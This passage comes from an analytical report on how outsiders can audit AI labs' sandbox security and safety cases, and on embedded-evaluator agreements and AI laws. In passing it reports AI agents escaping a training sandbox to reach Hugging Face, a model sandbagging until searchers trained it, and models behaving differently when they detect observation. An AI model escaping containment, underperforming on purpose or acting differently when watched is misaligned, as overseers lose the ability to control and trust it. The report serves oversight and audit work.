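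The terms of the offer matter as well, including who judges the claims. In 1997 the programmer Daniel J. Bernstein offered $500 for a security hole in qmail, his email server, and the reward became a well-known sign of the program's quality. In 2005 the researcher Georgi Guninski reported several flaws. Bernstein, who judged the claims himself, refused to pay, arguing that the flaws mattered only on machines set up in a way that nobody used. In 2020 the security company Qualys showed that attackers could exploit one of them in a common installation.

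Another difficulty is that the public cannot reach an AI lab's internal training systems. The lab could publish a copy of its sandbox for people to attack, but they would be testing only the copy. To make an unclaimed reward informative, the lab should publish how many people took part, roughly how long they spent and what access they had. It should also let someone else decide which claims deserve payment.

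### Attacking a safety case

These methods produce evidence, and a safety case organises it into an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls safety cases "defensible" arguments, so an outsider can fairly test one by challenging it. A typical safety case has a main claim, for example that a training run will not lead to unauthorised access to outside systems. Smaller claims support it, and evidence supports each of those.

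In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation, but not the use of a model after training. An outsider should therefore first check whether anyone has made a separate safety case for that use.

People who write a safety case naturally look for evidence that supports it. In *eliminative argumentation*, they look for reasons to doubt it and try to remove them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, trace the idea to the philosopher Francis Bacon, who thought that confidence in a hypothesis grows as people identify and remove such doubts. Someone who wants to know whether a cellar stays dry would learn more by listing what could make it wet, such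 as a cracked pipe or a blocked drain, and checking each one than by visiting ten times and finding it dry.

*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) distinguishes doubts about a claim from doubts about its evidence. If a model has an open route to the internet, the claim that it is contained is false. A clean test report is worthless if the detector was faulty, even if the claim is true. The step from the evidence to the claim can also be in doubt. An accurate test may not support the conclusion, for instance if it used a weaker model than the one in training.

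An outsider can attack a safety case by listing its assumptions, looking for a reason why each might be false, and recording whatever doubt the lab's evidence does not remove. For a training environment, part of the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Why it could be false | Evidence that would reduce the doubt | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the internet | A service it uses has its own connection | Attacks on every service the agent can touch | Services missing from the inventory |
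| Monitors notice an escape | They do not cover this environment | A staged escape in each environment | Escapes unlike the staged ones |
| Somebody stops the run in time | Staff are unsure who may decide | An unannounced drill at night | Several alerts at once |
| Red-teaming used a strong enough attacker | The model improves during training | New attacks with later versions | Abilities gained since the last attack |

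In the September escape, the first and third assumptions failed, but the second held because the monitors raised an alert. OpenAI's guidance, published a week later, addresses several of these doubts. According to The Indian Express, it recommends attacking every service a model could touch and using an alert system that pauses a run automatically instead of waiting for a person to decide. It also recommends red-teaming with *checkpoints*, which are versions of the model saved during training. This makes the attacker more realistic, but the model keeps learning after each checkpoint, so the fourth doubt remains in part.

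Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by how many of the identified doubts the evidence has eliminated. This helps track progress, but eliminating seven doubts out of eight does not mean the system is 87.5 per cent likely to be safe, since the remaining doubt may be the most serious. The list can also be incomplete, so outsiders should write their own before they read the lab's.

Recording the remaining doubts prevents a customer from unknowingly accepting unfinished safety work. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had generally assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards on their list open, and their customer did not know this when it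 accepted the work. The customer might have refused it if the first page had listed those open hazards.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

For some small parts of a system, engineers can replace testing with proof. They write a *specification* of exactly what a program must do, then construct a mathematical proof that the program always does it. A computer checks every step. Anyone with the files can rerun the check, so an outsider doesn't have to trust the lab or estimate how good its searchers were. A proof also covers every input that the specification allows, including inputs no attacker has thought of.

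Formal verification is practical for at least some software. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023) surveys verified systems in use and examines whether some kinds of system are unsuited to the method. In an AI lab, a good candidate might be the small program that controls which data may enter or leave a sandbox. Nobody currently knows how to prove that a large language model will never try to escape its sandbox.

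A proof about a program can be relied on only if its assumptions about everything around the program are true. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems, each designed to run across several computers, and found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Many could crash servers, return wrong results or invalidate the guarantees that the proofs were supposed to give. The bugs arose because the verified parts relied on false assumptions.

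The same research also offers some evidence in favor of proof. *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017), a message to a mailing list on system safety, quotes the researchers as saying that they searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves. All 16 bugs were where the verified parts met something else, including the specifications and the tools.

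*Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on a paper by Fonseca and colleagues, gives examples of what a proof leaves out. The program still depends on an unverified operating system, and the specification may guarantee too much or too little. An outsider who receives a proof should therefore rerun it, check that the specification describes the property people care about, and confirm that the lab is running the program that the proof covers. The outsider should then focus most testing on the program's connections with unverified software, where Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs they reported.

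### A combined audit and the claim it would support

An outsider could combine these methods in one audit:

1. The lab freezes a copy of its training environment and registers the scope, attackers, effort and stopping rule. The outsider checks the inventory against bills and network records.
2. The outsider plants 40 flaws of several kinds in the copy.
3. The lab's team and a separate team search the copy and hand in all their findings at the same time.
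4. The outsider matches the lists, estimates how many flaws remain and re-examines a sample of the dismissed findings.
5. The lab repairs the real flaws. The outsider retests the repairs, looks for variants and checks a sample of live machines.
6. The outsider samples the activity records of the previous months for unreported incidents.
7. The outsider attacks the safety case, using the results so far, and publishes the doubts that remain.

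Public rewards can run all year, since nobody can predict when someone will claim one. If the lab can do only part of this plan, planting flaws is probably the best place to start, because it lets the lab measure how informative a search is even when the search finds nothing. The whole audit would take far longer than the 11 days OpenAI paused its training in the autumn. A lab might do the full audit once or twice a year and a shorter version, with fewer planted flaws and a retest of recent repairs, after each important change.

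Imagine that the two teams together find 32 of the 40 planted flaws and 24 real ones. The lab could then publish a statement like this:

> Between 1 February and 12 March 2027, two separate teams searched a copy of our training environment, as it stood on 25 January, for ways an agent could reach the internet. They used agents built on two companies' models, with access to the source code and a total of 4,000 days of agent time. Together they found 32 of 40 flaws that an outside examiner had planted, which suggests they can find 64 to 91 per cent of flaws of those kinds. They also found 24 real flaws. We have repaired all 24, and the examiner has retested the repairs. We estimate that about six similar flaws remain, but there could be as many as 13. This statement expires on 12 June, or earlier if we change the network boundary or train a more capable model.

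A third team could test this claim by searching the same copy after the repairs. If it found 25 more flaws of the same kinds, the estimate would have been far too low. The claim covers only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant or look for, and its figures depend on real flaws being about as easy to find as planted ones.

The sentence about the six remaining flaws is useful to the people who have to decide whether training can resume, though a lab's lawyers would probably dislike it. It lets those people ask whether the monitors and the automatic stop would limit the damage if an agent found one of the six.

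## Independence, access and the right to publish

Outsiders can run these tests only if the lab gives them access and a copy of its training environment, and accepts that the results may embarrass it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside examiners access close to an employee's, then spent weeks negotiating what that access would include.

### The case for leaving the search to the lab

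A lab's engineers know how their systems fit together, while outside reviewers spend much of a short visit learning this. The lab also has the best models for finding security gaps. It can use a new model months before outsiders can, and run thousands of copies on its own computers. An outside team using a public model may miss gaps that the lab's newest model would find in an afternoon.

Insiders can make repairs faster too. An engineer who finds a wrong setting can correct it within the hour, whereas an outsider has to write a report and persuade somebody to act on it. An internal search also exposes no secrets. A list of unrepaired gaps would be very useful to an attacker, so every extra reader adds some risk.

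Labs have their own reasons to search hard for security gaps, since an escape can bring lawsuits and halt training. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, thinks safety is each company's own job. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes his advice that a company should not release a product if it doubts the product's safety. That advice works for products, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, before any release.

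### What an outsider adds

Outsiders bring different assumptions, although nobody has shown that they find more gaps than a fresh inside team with the same skills and time. Their clearer advantage is that other people can rely on what they report. In his September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that although his company's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

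Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI thinks labs' published evaluations may not represent how they use their models internally, where some safeguards are switched off (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Readers can't correct for that difference without knowing which safeguards are off.

Rival labs need this assurance as well. Amodei wants companies to agree on limits to the pace of AI development, and no company will keep to a limit for long if it suspects the others are cheating.

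For most of the work, the two approaches are compatible. The lab can look for gaps and fix them while an outsider checks how well it did so. The approaches conflict when the evidence an examiner needs is also a trade secret. For example, a change in a model's design could make its written reasoning a poorer guide to its behaviour, but competitors would also like to see that design. Timing is another source of conflict, because a proper audit takes weeks and idle training systems are expensive. And if the lab and the examiner disagree about what the public should learn, one of them has to make the final decision.

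### From the September promises to the November agreements

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed on 12 September that every leading AI company host *embedded evaluators*, outside examiners who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He committed Anthropic to this whatever other companies did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

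Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that both labs were still seeking strict editorial control in private negotiations on 5 October, according to two people with knowledge of the talks. Anthropic responded that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. One of the two people said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October.

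On 14 October METR published its terms, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions of narrowly defined kinds. METR may object to these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

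OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will test whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training.

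| Arrangement | Access | Staff interviews | Payment | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Code and documents, under escort | Some technical staff | Not stated | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions | 61-page private report, short public summary |
| Amodei's proposal, September | Like that of internal risk teams | Direct access to staff | Not stated | Sensitive material only | No editorial control by Anthropic |
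| Altman's pledge, September | "Employee-like" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later |
| Accenture at Anthropic, September | Promised as comparable to an employee's; more limited at first | Promised | Anthropic pays | Not settled | Anthropic reserves approval for new firms |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Like that of risk teams, without customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share | METR's own funds | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | No veto |
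| METR at OpenAI, November | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Not stated | METR takes no money from AI companies | Not stated | Not stated |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Selected models, data and monitoring records for four months | OpenAI chooses the staff | Not stated | Confidential material, including evidence | Two reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Selected models, tests and safety case documents for six weeks | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing about internal-only models |
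| Goodfire at OpenAI, November | "Deep access", with no public definition | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Not stated | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI, with some findings public |

The November terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi points out that the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and that none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He still thinks the four evaluators are good choices and the work is worthwhile. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its plan to keep working with several outside groups.

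METR's October proposal for alignment assessments had called for a broad survey of misbehaviour by a developer's agents, with access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower.

Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions an escape that OpenAI never disclosed, Apollo must leave it out of the report if OpenAI declines to confirm it and Apollo finds no other evidence. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the report's conclusions. Readers of the summer pilot's public summary had no comparable explanation of its redactions.

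The four November projects, as OpenAI has described them, cover the behaviour of models and the tests and monitors meant to catch it. None involves searching for ways out of a sandbox, and OpenAI's November security sprint is separate from these agreements. Even if all four evaluators report good results, outsiders will learn little about how many network flaws remain.

### Leaks to rivals

Labs fear that an evaluator who learns how they build models will take the knowledge to a competitor. The fear is reasonable, since the few qualified organisations tend to work with several labs.

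In the summer pilot, researchers from METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI computers that never left the building, and The Straits Times reports that the researchers were escorted on site. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic is kept separate from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds model architecture by default but says it will generally try to share it when a question requires it.

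These precautions have drawbacks. The Indian Express reports that the negotiators discussed having lab employees watch evaluators at work, but staff may speak less freely with a colleague in the room. Another idea was to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would reduce an already small supply of evaluators and make it harder to compare labs.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a lab that sees a test in advance can prepare for it. If an examiner plans to plant 40 flaws in a copy of the lab's software and keeps the list on a company laptop, the result is useful only if the lab's searchers can't read that laptop. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly.

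### Working beside the people under review

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that embedded auditors will come to see the staff as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

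But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. An examiner who stays away to remain impartial may never hear about an alert that staff dismissed or a forgotten server. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner answers to a public authority and can't be removed by the bank.

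Rotating the evaluators would help a little, but rotation alone did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors accurate. A lab could keep a resident team that knows the systems well and have a second group, which doesn't socialize with the lab's staff, repeat a random sample of the resident team's work.

### Commercial ties

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years, and that no standards yet existed for evaluators' access or reporting.

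Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December and planned to have about 30,000 Accenture staff trained to use Claude. Accenture therefore earns money from Anthropic's success as well as from examining its risks.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions. Evaluators should not belong to AI companies or answer to them, should have no "other significant commercial business with them", and should accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Anthropic said when it announced the partnership that the work was urgent enough for it to pay directly, but that in the long run the money should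 come from a shared pool or from governments. Such funding would resemble the central fund that paid the auditors in Gujarat.

Clubic lists Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that requirement fully while Anthropic pays its fees. For now, Accenture also has more limited access and publication rights than METR.

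David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that METR is independent, pointing to its links with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives give it money. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR relies on donations from individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AISI. This funding model removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but while access is voluntary, a lab can still punish an unwelcome report by offering the evaluator less access next time.

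Employees can feel similar pressure. Three safety researchers closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation later left OpenAI. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed them, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Even if the company was right, the dismissals could make other staff more careful in interviews. All three consider the November terms a retreat from Altman's promise.

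### Too few people

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since nobody can audit work they don't understand. Few organisations could assemble such a team. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who wrote that six people cannot audit a leading AI lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its paperwork.

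The volume of material supports him. Anthropic's wider search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. Six evaluators each reading 100 a day would need about 2,200 years to read them all.

No sensible examiner would try to read everything. A few people can check a random sample, recheck the dismissed alerts or measure how many planted flaws the lab's search found, but they can't promise to have looked everywhere. AI agents can read much more, but they made mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation, so people would have to check their work, and there are too few people to do that. The money from Anthropic and Accenture may pay to train more evaluators over five years. Until then, a team of six should choose one or two questions, and readers of its findings should remember which questions it examined.

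### Reviews that reassure without examining

An audit can reassure the public without testing much, as DigiNotar's did. METR has tried to avoid this by asking people, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Its early work with the labs was informal, it had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to influence a release.

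Redactions can create the same false comfort. Chiodo thinks that a lab which reserves the right to redact has already failed on safety. Edwards expects redactions to depend on politics and commerce. Amodei's rule against hiding a finding because it is unfavourable is only a partial answer, because labs can usually give another reason for a redaction. For example, a sentence about a weak monitor may both embarrass the lab and help an attacker, and an outsider who sees only the redaction can't tell why the lab removed it.

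A fair compromise would let a lab redact the details of a finding, while the evaluator reports how serious it is and whether the lab has dealt with it. METR's right to dispute Anthropic's redactions publicly is a step towards this.

Models may also behave better when they are being examined. Transluce found in August that advanced models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but answers to AI lab employees tended to be more cautious. Chiodo concludes that examiners need to sample what a model does when it hasn't detected that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past activity don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points hold, because a sample can show how often a known problem occurs, but finding a new one usually requires deliberately trying to provoke it.

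The best protection against empty reassurance is a report that states its own limits. METR stated the limits of its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which examined only whether the model could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR explicitly said it had not assessed the model's alignment. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

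### Levels of access and levels of assurance

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) made an early argument for deep access. It argued that auditors with only *black-box* access, who can send a model inputs and read its outputs, can miss serious problems and struggle to explain the ones they find. With *white-box* access, an auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings and train it further. *Outside-the-box* access covers the code, data, documents and internal test results that show how the developer built and used the model.

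The sandbagging game supports them on one point, since the searchers missed a model and exposed it only after they were allowed to train it. Outside-the-box access probably matters most for sandbox escapes, because the flaw usually lies in the network or the software around the model, and studying the model will not reveal a forgotten connection.

Anthropic now gives evaluators access in three tiers, which also determine what they may publish. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR is in the third tier, with access like an employee's and publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

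Access alone doesn't determine how far anyone should trust an audit's conclusion, because an auditor who saw a great deal may still have relied on the lab to select it. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and its co-authors therefore proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* for audits of leading AI companies. The first is a time-limited audit of a particular system. The second covers more of the company and relies less on its statements. At the third and fourth, auditors must be able to rule out serious deception by the company, and the fourth also involves continuous verification. Under the proposal, the first level is a baseline for advanced AI and the second is a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

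METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic show why the distinction is useful. For one review, METR (2025) received an unredacted risk report, an internal critique of it and written answers, and interviewed important employees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also drew on unredacted material. METR had good access to documents, but it was examining an argument Anthropic had written, so the review would probably have missed any incident that the report's writers didn't know about.

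A lab's claim that it found every gap a stated attacker could find needs a high level of assurance, because the lab could make it look true by leaving failed searches out of the log. An examiner would have to obtain billing and network records directly. Apollo, by contrast, accepted terms under which some of its findings may rest on a formal statement from OpenAI.

### What the law requires

On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that it is one page long and that Trump called the approach "self-policing". The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team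 that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

According to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outsider assesses whether a lab's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This tests the lab's own plan, and a firewall can operate as intended while leaving open a route that nobody considered. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack other systems, which covers unknown gaps, but they rely on their internal controls for this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

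European law comes closer to requiring an open-ended search. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing to identify serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure. Adversarial testing can reveal gaps that no plan mentions. But the developer may do the testing itself, and the tests concern the model more than the sandbox around it. A voluntary code of practice adds outside evaluators with "appropriate" access, but doesn't explain what "appropriate" means in practice. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which gives outsiders access that doesn't depend on the developer's invitation.

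Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If the auditor only has to check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, a lab with a weak plan can pass, while a lab that did only half of the ambitious search it promised can fail. The audit would cover unknown gaps if the plan included a search for them or if the auditor had to judge whether the plan was good enough. Even then, labs rebuild their training environments within weeks, so a yearly audit would describe a system that had already changed.

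California's auditor registry can make it easier to check an auditor's qualifications and history, but a registered auditor may still look only at paperwork. SB 53, the state's main law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This also holds them to plans they wrote themselves, though they must report critical incidents, which can alert the state to an unforeseen gap after an agent has used it.

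In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, which could undermine the European, Californian and New York laws. Amodei now wants access to be a legal duty. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists embedded evaluators and testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. Such a law could settle who chooses the evaluators and who pays them. To deal with unknown gaps, it would also have to require a search whose sensitivity someone outside the lab has measured.
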